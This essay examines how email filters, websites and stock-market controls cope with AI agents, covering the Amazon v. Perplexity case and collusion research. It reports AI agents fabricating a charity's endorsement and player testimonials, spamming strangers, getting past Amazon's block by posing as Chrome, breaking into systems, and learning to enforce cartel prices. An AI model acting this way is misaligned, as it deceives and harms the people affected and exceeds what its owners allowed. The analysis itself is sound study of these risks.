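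In autumn 2025 Sage told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. One of them built a tool for checking whether people qualified for benefits, and the agents running on Anthropic's Claude models began promoting it to charities. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, published by the project itself, recounts what followed. One charity, Heifer International, replied to decline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported the refusal to the other agents but added that Heifer had "validated" the tool. The claim grew over dozens of emails, until Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Later, when Sage told the agents to create a popular daily puzzle game, they invented player numbers and testimonials to show games journalists.

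In two weeks the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained false statements. Anthropic trains its models to avoid deception, and Tekofsky found no sign in the agents' written reasoning that they intended to lie. Opus 4.1's notes included both the refusal and the claim of validation, and it seems not to have noticed the contradiction. Given the same goals, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful. Of OpenAI's models, o3 sent none and GPT-5 sent seven, with the same kind of invention as Claude's. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the choice of model can matter a good deal to the people who receive the emails.

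Only a few dozen of the 300 emails reached anybody, because the agents had made up most of the addresses, not because a filter or the agents' scruples stopped them. That protection didn't last long. On Christmas Day 2025, Sage set the goal "Do random acts of kindness", and Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank famous programmers. It found the address of Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change he had made, which brings up the author's email address. Willison (2025) reconstructed the episode from the project's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. The agent had already written to Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, two other designers of programming languages. Pike posted a furious reply on the social network Bluesky.

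A spam filter would probably have had little reason to block the email. It came from a Google Workspace account on Sage's own domain, so it would normally pass authentication, and the account had sent only 59 messages in all. The text was courteous and accurate enough, and it disclosed that an AI had written it. Neither Tekofsky nor Willison reports a filter stopping any of the project's emails, and Pike's went to his inbox. A filter strict enough to block this one would also block letters from real admirers.

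Sage then added an instruction to the agents' prompt not to send unsolicited email. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, wrote that the agents were "switching their approach completely". The change appears to have worked at once and required nothing of the outsiders, but this is an early report from the people responsible and doesn't prove that the agents kept following the instruction.

Willison at first thought that taking away the agents' email accounts would have been better than asking them to stop. He then realised that an agent with free use of a browser could register for webmail elsewhere, so even a technical restriction would have relied partly on the agents' willingness to follow instructions. Sage, the agents' owner, meant no harm and cared about the complaints, but it did nothing in November, when the agents were writing to charities. It took an angry and well-known recipient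 to bring about the change. The owners who fill Sloan's inbox want their emails to go out, so they are unlikely to tell their agents to stop.

### When the recipient reads and replies

If the agent decides to send an email and the filter lets it through, the seller has to rely on his own judgment. If he ignores strangers, the agent's skill with words makes no difference. But he is trying to sell a camera, so he will probably answer, and the agent can then use that skill in conversation.

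*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI or a human who tried to change their minds. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, conversations with ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, those with elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3, and those with AI by about 14. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

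The advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it only matched the debaters, who had been coached by then. This limit would give the seller little protection, since an agent that writes short emails at a human pace may still argue as well as a coached champion.

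Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The seller can't easily check an invented rival offer, and nothing in these results suggests that he would sense it was false.

The danger may be smaller outside the laboratory. The participants had signed up for paid research, and a typical conversation in the first study lasted 14 minutes. Few people would talk to a stranger's agent for that long. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the effects faded. After a median of ten months, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. Fading matters for political campaigns, but the seller decides only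 once, and by the time he has second thoughts he has already sold the camera. He would do better to ask for a link to the rival offer than to trust his sense of whether the buyer is honest.

### What stricter filtering costs

Email providers could respond by trusting strangers less, and they may already be doing so. Alaa reports in *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says* that the share of mail reaching Gmail inboxes fell from 90.97% to 81.57% between the first and third quarters of the year. The figures come from Validity, a company that sells email tools to marketers. Much of the missing mail may have been unwanted, but some was probably honest mail that was filtered because of other people's spam. Sloan similarly thinks AI-written promotion makes it harder for sincere people to write to strangers about their work.

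The provider also makes choices that its users might not. *Gmail verification program lets political campaigns escape its spam filter* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Google opened a program that lets verified political campaigns past Gmail's spam filter. A filter failure also affects everyone who relies on the filter, as in the early 2026 breakdown described in TechRepublic's *Gmail Spam Filter Breakdown Affects 1.8B Users*.

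Google also plans a control on the sending side. According to *Google Requires AI Agents to Use MCP for Gmail Data in 2027* (Touil, 2026), from February 2027 AI agents will have to reach Gmail data through special Google servers instead of the interface that other software uses. The servers use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. This should help Google identify which accounts have agents attached, and perhaps let it limit what those agents send. But the AI Village agents opened Gmail in a browser and clicked the buttons, as a person would, so the new rule will miss agents like them unless Google can tell them apart from human users.

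## Websites: bot detection and the case of Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent using Gmail through a browser looks to Google much like a person, and every other website has the same trouble telling them apart. A self-hosted agent shopping for a camera will open listing pages, run searches and perhaps log in to a shop with its owner's password. The shop is then an outsider too, and it may have reasons to keep agents away, since they can copy its pages, tie up its servers, buy out scarce stock or ignore the advertisements that pay for the site. A listing site that turns agents away also gives some protection to its sellers, including the man selling the camera.

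Several of the defenses open to a website work only if the agent, or whoever built it, is honest about what it is.

### Asking agents to identify themselves

The oldest defense is robots.txt, a plain text file that web developers began using in 1994. The site's owner puts it at a standard address and lists which programs should stay out of which pages. A crawler, a program that collects pages in bulk for a search engine or an AI company, is supposed to read the file before it fetches anything else. Nothing enforces the list, so if a program never opens the file, the server sends it the pages anyway.

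In August 2025 Amazon changed its robots.txt file to restrict bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. This can work when the site knows a program's name and the company behind the program wants to be seen to obey. But when Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop for its user, in September 2026, Amazon had no name for it to put in the file, as Manic (2026) points out in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*. A site can write one rule for all programs and make exceptions for the search engines that bring it customers, but that rule too affects only programs that check the file. Some AI companies also say the file applies to crawlers that roam the web by themselves, and not to a program that fetches a page because a person asked for it. Most of what a self-hosted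 agent does is in response to such requests.

Compliance with robots.txt is hard to measure for a similar reason. A server's log records whatever name each visitor gives. A researcher can catch a crawler that identifies itself and then takes a forbidden page, but will count a program that gives the name of an ordinary browser as a person. Compliance rates therefore cover only the programs that identify themselves, and the others probably comply less.

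The name comes from the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser or other program normally sends with every request. Whoever writes the software chooses the text. An agent that drives an ordinary copy of Chrome will send Chrome's string even if nobody meant to deceive. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes that browsers, privacy tools and testing software leave out identifying strings every day, so a site can't treat a missing name as proof of bad intent.

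Names are also easy to fake, since any program can claim to be Google's crawler. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard promoted by the network company Cloudflare, addresses this by signing web requests, much as DKIM signs email. The agent's operator signs the requests with a private key and publishes the matching public key on its own domain, so that sites can check the signatures. Each signature covers the site's name and an expiry time, so a copied signature won't work on another site or after it expires.

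A signature system doesn't directly stop an agent that doesn't cooperate. The agent can leave its requests unsigned, and a shop can't refuse unsigned requests without also refusing its human customers. The system does help agents that identify themselves, because a site can let them in and be stricter with other automated traffic. But it may not help someone who runs an agent at home. He can publish a key on his own domain, but site owners won't be familiar with it, and a site that admits only a short list of large companies will shut his agent out however well it behaves.

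### Detecting agents that do not

Behavioural detection works without the visitor's cooperation. A detector scores each visit on signals such as the network address, browser details, the rhythm of clicks and the number of pages requested. It is good at spotting a machine that requests 50,000 product pages in an hour. A self-hosted agent that views six camera listings over its owner's home connection, logged in to its owner's account, is much harder to spot. Some agent makers also change their software to get past detectors, and sites then have to update their detectors.

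Bot detectors sometimes block human customers by mistake. Suppose that a shop gets 100,000 visits a day, 2,000 of them from agents, and that its detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. It stops 1,800 agents and 980 people, so more than a third of the visitors it turns away are human. The detector's seller could still truthfully advertise it as 98.8% accurate, though a detector that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate. The share of people among blocked visitors falls as agents become more common. If agents made 20,000 of the 100,000 visits, the same detector would stop 18,000 agents and only 800 people. People who browse in unusual ways, for instance with a screen reader or through a privacy service, are likely to be overrepresented among those wrongly blocked.

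Because of these errors, many sites challenge a suspicious visitor before blocking it. The familiar challenge is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that is supposed to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as reading distorted letters or picking out the photographs with traffic lights. It works without the visitor's honesty, but only if machines are bad at the puzzle, and current models read images well. A CAPTCHA also tests only whether a human is available at that moment, and the owner of a self-hosted agent often is. Honest customers who get a puzzle lose a few seconds, and some blind customers can't solve it at all.

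Other sites make the visitor's computer do a small calculation. If the calculation takes two seconds, a scraper needs about 23 days of computing to get a million pages, while an agent needs only two seconds to get one.

Amazon's experience with Perplexity shows how quickly a technical barrier can fail. Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. On August 19, 2025, Amazon put up a barrier to keep Comet out of customers' private accounts. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got past it, according to Amazon's later complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

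### The complaint and the injunction

In a cease-and-desist letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity had once agreed to keep AI agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies reached terms, but had then changed course. Amazon also accused Perplexity of hiding Comet's activity by identifying it as Google Chrome. It maintained that agents had to act openly in its store and that it had not allowed Comet in.

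On November 4, Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in San Francisco under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking, and a similar California statute. Perplexity said publicly that Amazon was threatening user choice and did not believe in a customer's right "to have an assistant or an employee acting on your behalf" (quoted in CX Dive).

The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", and the two companies disagreed about whose authorization counted. Comet's users had let the Assistant into their accounts, but Amazon had not authorized it. An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, favoured Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes how the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in 2016 that a platform could revoke a third party's access even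 when users had willingly shared their passwords. Continuing to access the platform after a cease-and-desist letter then counted as unauthorized access.

Judge Maxine Chesney followed that approach. On March 9, 2026 she granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case is pending and requires the plaintiff to show that it will probably win. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. The order barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained that way. The order never took effect, because the judge allowed a week for an appeal and the Ninth Circuit put it on hold on the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let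 Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### Who "accessed" Amazon's computers

On August 4, 2026, a three-judge panel threw out the injunction. The judges based their decision on whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all, a question that comes before authorization, and they hardly discussed authorization itself.

Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how the panel understood the software. Comet runs on the user's computer. When the user asks its Assistant to find an item, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The browser then requests the page from Amazon, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

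The panel applied two points about the statute to these facts. First, the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or a company, and the Assistant is neither. Second, the Supreme Court explained in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that access means entering a computer system or a part of one. In the panel's view, Perplexity's receiving pictures and sending advice did not count as entering, and only the user had entered, with the Assistant as a tool. Amazon objected that an agent does far more than a browser that passively displays pages, while Perplexity compared it to Safari filling in a shopper's address at checkout. The panel didn't decide which comparison was better.

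The panel did not overrule *Power Ventures* either. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the defendant's own systems in that case had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If using an agent against a shop's wishes were hacking, ordinary shoppers could face prosecution. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. The California statute defines access more broadly but is still aimed at the person who gains access or causes it.

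The panel also found that Amazon had shown little harm. The judges thought its argument that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price was weak and abstract, and its security concerns did not convince them.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group whose brief the panel praised for its technical description, said the ruling was right about both the law and the software. It worries that large companies will use the CFAA to bully people who build tools for others. That concern seems justified, but the ruling makes too much depend on which computer sends the last message. JOLT Digest, an online publication of Harvard's technology law journal, observes that agents are moving from users' machines to their providers' servers. Muse already runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).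 Muse and Comet do the same thing for a shopper who wants toilet paper, yet on the panel's reasoning Meta looks more exposed to a hacking claim than Perplexity.

### The limits of the ruling and what followed

The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They ruled on the evidence available at an early stage, so a fuller record could change the result. As Cooley notes, a court might find that an agent's maker had itself gained access if the agent were more autonomous or the maker's servers contacted the website directly. The panel also left open tort claims, such as interference with property, and in a footnote preserved Amazon's power to control access through its terms of service.

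Breaking a website's user agreement can be expensive. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the case of hiQ Labs, which collected public profiles from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit held that this was not hacking, but the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

Amazon first petitioned the Ninth Circuit on August 18 to reconsider the ruling, arguing that the panel had weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The court refused on September 10.

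Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, writes that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. The panel's decision depended on what those servers did, so the accusation could matter a good deal if Amazon proves it.

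Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Muse's users saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing. Amazon evidently recognised it anyway, so detection sometimes works on agents that don't identify themselves. A product that Meta runs for the public in its own cloud is probably much easier to recognise than one person's agent on a home computer. TechSpot reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

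### The shop's wishes and the shopper's

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's consent before they take orders for it. It thinks a company that offers to buy things from other businesses should do so openly and accept a refusal. Amazon also says it is worried about security, because it believes Muse captures and stores customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use a password without seeing it. A shop also has to deal with the complaint when an agent orders the wrong thing.

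Amazon also has commercial reasons to block agents. Its advertising brought in $68 billion last year, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot. Perplexity told the court that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. Amazon has also tested its own feature, Buy For Me, which purchases goods from other companies' websites. A small newspaper or recipe site that depends on advertising has the same interest in human visitors, and could close without them.

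The delivery-app comparison suits Muse better than it suits a self-hosted agent. A delivery company builds a business on other people's restaurants. Someone who uses their own software to buy toilet paper is more like a person who sends an assistant to the shop with a list, and few shops would ask the assistant to leave. The shop has a stronger case for blocking an agent that takes something from other customers. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, cites *Ticketmaster v. RMG* in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to grab scarce concert tickets in 2007, and Ticketmaster won on several legal theories.

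Goldman warns that if terms of service can bar any tool a site's owner dislikes, people may incur serious liability just by failing to read the terms before a visit. But he thinks site owners need some legal power to exclude hostile visitors, and he expects them to claim more power than they need.

### When the owner is also the user

The panel's reasoning favoured Perplexity because there was a user between it and Amazon. With a self-hosted agent, the owner is also the user, so under that reasoning he is the one who accessed the shop's computers. He chose the software, gave the instruction and owns or rents the computer that contacted the shop. If his agent uses a company's model over the internet, that company, like Perplexity, probably hasn't accessed the shop's computers, because it receives the page's contents and returns the next step, much as Perplexity's servers did.

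That doesn't make the owner a hacker. He has permission to use his own account, and *Van Buren* held that a person who may use part of a system does not break the CFAA by using it for an improper purpose. The panel's worry about prosecuting shoppers supports the same conclusion. But the panel did not decide whether a shop may withdraw a customer's permission to enter through an agent, and Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the users themselves. An owner who orders his agent to break into somebody else's account is in a much worse position, because he has used a tool to do what the statute forbids.

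The law offers the least protection when nobody ordered the break-in. Suppose the owner asks for a cheap camera, and the agent gets into the seller's account to see the lowest price he would accept. The agent can't "access" anything under the CFAA because it is not a person. The owner can, but the CFAA requires intent, and he didn't know about the break-in. Techdirt reports a general view that the CFAA probably doesn't cover two incidents from July 2026 in which AI companies' own agents broke into other firms' systems, partly because no human decided to break in. The seller might still have a claim for the damage, if he could find the owner.

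Amazon can hold the agent's owner to a contract more easily than it could Perplexity, because he accepted its terms when he opened his account. It is unlikely to sue him over a small purchase, but it can close his account, and that threat is enough to deter many people. The threat is weaker on sites that don't require an account, where it may not be clear that the visitor agreed to any terms. Any site must also notice the agent before it can act.

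A notice like the one Amazon showed Muse's users might work even on a site that can't detect agents. A self-hosted agent reads the pages it visits, so it would see a request for agents to leave. A model trained to respect such requests might stop and ask its owner what to do. If the owner has told it to carry on regardless, whether it does depends on the model and how it was set up.

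## Stock exchanges: broker checks and market surveillance

A stock exchange has less need than a shop's website to work out which of its visitors are programs, because it expects programs and doesn't let strangers in. Anyone who wants to buy shares needs an account with a broker, a firm that can send orders to the exchange or pass them to another firm that can. The outsiders here are the people on the other side of the trades, such as a retired teacher who sells some shares to pay for a new roof. She never learns who bought them, so if the buyer has pushed the price down by trickery, she depends almost entirely on the brokers, the exchange and the regulators to protect her.

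### The route of an order

In the United States, the first check happens at the broker. Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010 by the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires a broker with access to an exchange to set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for itself, and to block orders that would exceed them. The broker must also block orders that look like duplicates or whose price or size looks like a mistake. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that these controls comply with the rule. The rule also covers customers who place their own orders through the broker's access, so an order from a self-hosted agent gets the same checks as any other.

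Suppose an agent is meant to buy 100 shares at $50 for an owner with $100,000 in his account. If it orders 100,000 shares, the credit limit stops the $5 million order. If it orders 100 shares ten times, the $50,000 total is within the limit, and only the check for duplicates can catch the error.

The exchange can then stop trading for everybody. American stock exchanges pause trading in a share for several minutes if its price moves too far too quickly. Exchanges and regulators later carry out surveillance, searching the records for signs of forbidden conduct such as spoofing. Spoofers mislead other traders about supply or demand by placing orders they intend to cancel. A broker checking one of these orders can't tell it from any other, because the spoofing is visible only in the whole series of orders and cancellations.

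### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, was subject to Rule 15c3-5 when its software failed on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the failure began with an update to Knight's program for splitting customers' orders into smaller ones and sending them to the exchanges. A technician forgot to copy the update to one of the program's eight servers, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but a 2005 change disabled the count. The update reused the switch that had once turned the old code on.

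When customers' orders reached the eighth server, the old code therefore started running, with no working check for when to stop. It turned 212 small orders into 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares, in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up holding $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, had sold $3.15 billion of shares it hadn't meant to sell, and lost more than $460 million.

Knight's checks came before the program that failed, and nothing compared the orders leaving that program with the orders that had entered it. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Senior staff watched the position grow on a monitoring screen that didn't show the limits. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails naming the disabled code, but nobody acted on them. During the failure,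 Knight's engineers removed the update from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to those servers as well.

Knight's controls did not protect the people who traded that morning. In 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. The SEC found that some traders got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones. The other traders presumably gained overall from Knight's loss, though not those who bought at the top. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

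The penalty was small beside the loss, but even the fear of such a loss hadn't made Knight careful enough. In October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could also send mistaken orders.

A check's position matters just as much for an AI agent. A spending limit in the agent's instruction file comes before the model, as Knight's checks came before the faulty program, whereas a limit at the broker applies to any order the agent sends it.

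### Navinder Sarao's cancelled orders

Unlike Knight, which sent its orders by mistake and had every reason to stop them, Navinder Sarao placed his deliberately. From his home in the United Kingdom, he traded mostly E-minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 index of American shares, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Buyers and sellers of a futures contract agree today on a price for a later date, and one E-mini is worth 50 times the index. Rule 15c3-5 covers securities, so it didn't apply to his futures trading, but he too had to go through a broker.

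The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Navinder Singh Sarao* (2015) describes in detail his use of a method prosecutors call layering. On the morning of April 27, 2010, when the cheapest E-mini on offer cost $1,200.00, he placed five offers to sell at slightly higher prices. They totaled 2,700 contracts, worth about $162 million, when the average order was for seven. To other traders, it looked as if many people wanted to sell. Whenever the price moved, his software moved his offers with it to keep them just out of buyers' reach. It changed them 1,967 times in under seven minutes and then cancelled them all, by which time the price was $1,192.00.

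An eight-point fall is worth $400 on each contract, so someone who sold 100 contracts before the fall and bought them back after it would make $40,000. Other things were surely moving the market too, but an expert who examined the data for the prosecutors concluded that prices typically fell while Sarao's offers were in place and recovered when he withdrew them. He repeated the manoeuvre 60 times that day and made about $821,000. The losers were people who sold while the price was artificially low, as the teacher might have done.

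On May 6, 2010, Sarao kept spoof offers in place from 11:17 a.m. to 1:40 p.m., making up between 20% and 29% of all visible offers to sell. Minutes later, American share prices collapsed in the Flash Crash, and the Dow Jones index fell 600 points in five minutes. The CME then paused trading in E-minis for five seconds, prices stopped falling, and most shares had recovered by two o'clock. Sarao's part in the crash is hard to judge, since he had cancelled his largest group of offers just before the steepest fall and regulators found other causes. The pause worked without anyone knowing who was to blame, but it did not address the spoofing.

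The exchanges had noticed Sarao early. The CME first contacted him in March 2009 about orders he placed and cancelled before the market opened. In March 2010 it told his broker that 1,613 attempts to trade had failed in five minutes because the orders were no longer there. A member of the broker's compliance staff saw that he was using automated software and "deleting a huge amount of orders a second". Sarao apologised and claimed he had been showing a friend what high-frequency traders do all day. That July, when the German exchange Eurex asked about similar conduct, he replied that he entered and deleted every order by hand. In 2014 he told the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, that he was "an old school point and click prop trader".

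His excuse about other traders was partly valid. Honest firms that offer to buy and sell all day also cancel most of their orders as prices change, so a high cancellation rate proves little. Surveillance has to look for a combination, such as very large orders on one side of the market that almost never trade and small ones on the other side that do. Even then, spoofing is an offence only if the trader meant to cancel the orders. Prosecutors could show Sarao's intent because a broker's records identified the program behind each order. One program had placed more than 99% of the layering orders and hardly any others. They also had an email from June 2009 in which he asked for a function to cancel an order "if the market gets close".

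British police arrested Sarao on April 21, 2015, six years after the CME's first query. By then he had made about $40 million from E-minis. Hagens Berman, a law firm, reported that its client, a whistleblower, had originally prompted the case, so it didn't come from surveillance alone. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016, according to the CFTC (2016), the American futures regulator. Hedgeweek reported that he admitted trying to manipulate the price tens of thousands of times, up to April 17, 2015, the day the CFTC filed its complaint. The gatekeepers had kept excellent records, which helped convict him, but for years they had accepted his answers.

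An AI agent told only to make money might discover that it can move a price by placing large orders and cancelling them before they are filled. Surveillance would work as well on the agent as on Sarao, since the pattern would be the same. Proving an offence would be harder if the owner had never heard of spoofing, but the broker could still close the account without proving anyone's intent.

### Collusion without an agreement

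Spoofing leaves a trail of cancelled orders, but collusion may be harder to detect. Suppose two traders both know a share is worth more than its price. If they compete, each buys heavily and the price soon rises towards the true value. If both hold back, the price rises less, and they buy more cheaply from people like the teacher. Investigators who suspected two human traders of arranging this could look for a phone call or an email, but two programs may settle into it without communicating.

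A standard economic model shows why traders can earn more by jointly holding back. The price moves by p = λy, where y is the total of all orders and λ is a fixed number. A trader who orders x units of something worth v earns (v − p)x, so a bigger order makes money on more units but also raises the price of each one. When two informed traders compete, each orders 0.71 units for every dollar by which the asset is undervalued. If they restrained themselves like a cartel, each would order 0.53 units and earn an eighth more. Each would then be tempted to order more, but in a true cartel the fear of retaliation prevents it.

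Dou and colleagues found in 2025 that trading programs could reach such profits by trial and error, without agreement, communication or intent, according to the survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). Some did so through the threat of punishment, and others because a shared flaw in how they learned made them all trade too cautiously.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, devised a way to tell these cases apart. They copied a simulated market mid-run, forced one program in the copy to cheat for one round, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. If two sellers both charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that enforces a cartel will cut its price too, to make cheating unprofitable.

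They first tested Q-learners, simple programs that keep a running score for each possible action. In a pricing game, when one program cut its price, its rival responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the cheater lost money. In the trading market, the programs went 86% of the way from competitive to cartel behaviour, even though a rival didn't react to cheating. They had given up bold orders because random noise made those orders look worse than they were.

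Tran and Yu then trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices. Some copies trained against a rival that always matched their last price, and others against one that kept undercutting them. When copies of the same kind later played each other, both kinds earned about 96% of the extra profit available to a cartel. The first kind ignored a price cut, while the second matched it in full, though only four of nine training runs produced a pair that enforced its high prices. Models that had only a prompt rarely punished a rival. GPT-5.5 traded at close to the competitive level, and GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions.

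Surveillance would struggle to tell the two kinds of Qwen model apart, because an exchange records only what happened and both would leave a record of steady high prices. An investigator would have to run the programs again, which is easier with some models than others. Copies of the models that Tran and Yu ran themselves gave the same answer 94 to 98% of the time, compared with 23 to 45% for models they reached over OpenAI's interface. With a self-hosted agent, the investigator would also need the owner to hand over its files.

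The law has a similar difficulty, because competition law targets agreements, and *Institutional AI* (2026) cites legal scholars who think algorithms blur the line between firms that agree and firms that merely act alike. It is unclear how often this happens outside simulations. Tran and Yu's tests mostly involved two players, while thousands of people trade a large company's shares, and any of them could profit by buying when the others held back. It is more likely with a thinly traded share, or in a market where a few sellers use agents to set their prices.

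### Trading without a broker

The stock market can work without relying on traders' honesty partly because traders reach it through only a few thousand brokers. These brokers can afford compliance departments, and a regulator can inspect them. Each broker knows its customers' names, and on the CME every order carries a code for the trader who sent it. Brokers also risk losing money and their licences. A trader banned by regulators will struggle to find a broker, whereas a spammer whose mail provider closes his account can open another within minutes.

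Some cryptocurrency markets lack most of these safeguards. On a decentralised exchange, anyone with a digital wallet can trade through software that runs on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. SEC chairman Paul Atkins pointed out in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026) that such a program can execute a trade, manage the collateral and settle the transaction by itself, often within seconds. American law assigns those jobs to separate firms, such as brokers, exchanges and clearing agencies. When one program does them all, no broker checks the order first, and there may be nobody who can pause the market.

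Public blockchains keep good records that anyone can read, but the records identify wallets, not people. A person or an AI agent can create any number of wallets and trade between them to make a coin look popular. Surveillance could detect a spoofer on such a market about as well as on the CME but leave investigators with no one to arrest. Some crypto trading goes through companies that can close customers' accounts, such as Coinbase, which opened a service for AI agents in June 2026.

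### AI agents with brokerage accounts

Ordinary investors can now hand their trading to an agent. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the broker Public began offering this in March 2026 and Robinhood followed on May 27. Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reports that Robinhood's customers connect an agent of their choice to an account separate from their other investments, and that the agent can spend only what they deposit there. Customers can approve each trade or let the agent trade without asking. Either way, the decisions count as the customer's own, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026). The separate account is meant to protect the customer, but it also limits the harm one agent can do to others.

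Robinhood says that it doesn't control, supervise or audit these agents. Atkins had said earlier that month that firms remain responsible for the tools they deploy, and that the SEC would not dictate which models they use. That leaves open who is responsible for a tool that the customer brings. In June, Representatives Bill Foster and Brad Sherman and five other Democrats asked Atkins 13 questions, including whether a customer's use of an outside agent relieves the broker of any duties and whether the SEC had required limits on funding or order size (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They wanted answers by July 31, but the SEC had apparently published none by mid-August.

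The rules are clearer for brokers' own use of agents. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warns in *GenAI* that an agent may exceed its user's authority, and suggests that firms track what agents do and restrict what they can do. Its existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* says the agents that firms are starting to explore include some that execute trades and some that watch for manipulation.

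The chief executive of Britain's FCA, Nikhil Rathi, warned in October 2026 that AI had magnified the risks of volatility and market abuse (Investment Week, *FCA chief*, 2026). The regulator published guidance the following month. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that move money or make investment decisions at speed and scale, and that it expects firms to work out which of these activities need its authorisation. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Someone who installs a free agent at home and connects it to his broker is none of these, so the broker is the only firm involved that the guidance clearly covers.

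Foster and Sherman also asked about herding, where agents with similar training all make the same trade. Pre-trade limits are badly suited to preventing this. If 50,000 owners each give an agent $2,000, and the agents run on the same model and misread the same news story, they could sell $100 million of one company's shares within minutes. Every order would be small, honest and within its customer's limit. Each broker would see only its own customers' share of the selling, and the exchange's trading pause would probably be the first check to take effect.

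## The matplotlib maintainer attacked by an AI agent in February 2026

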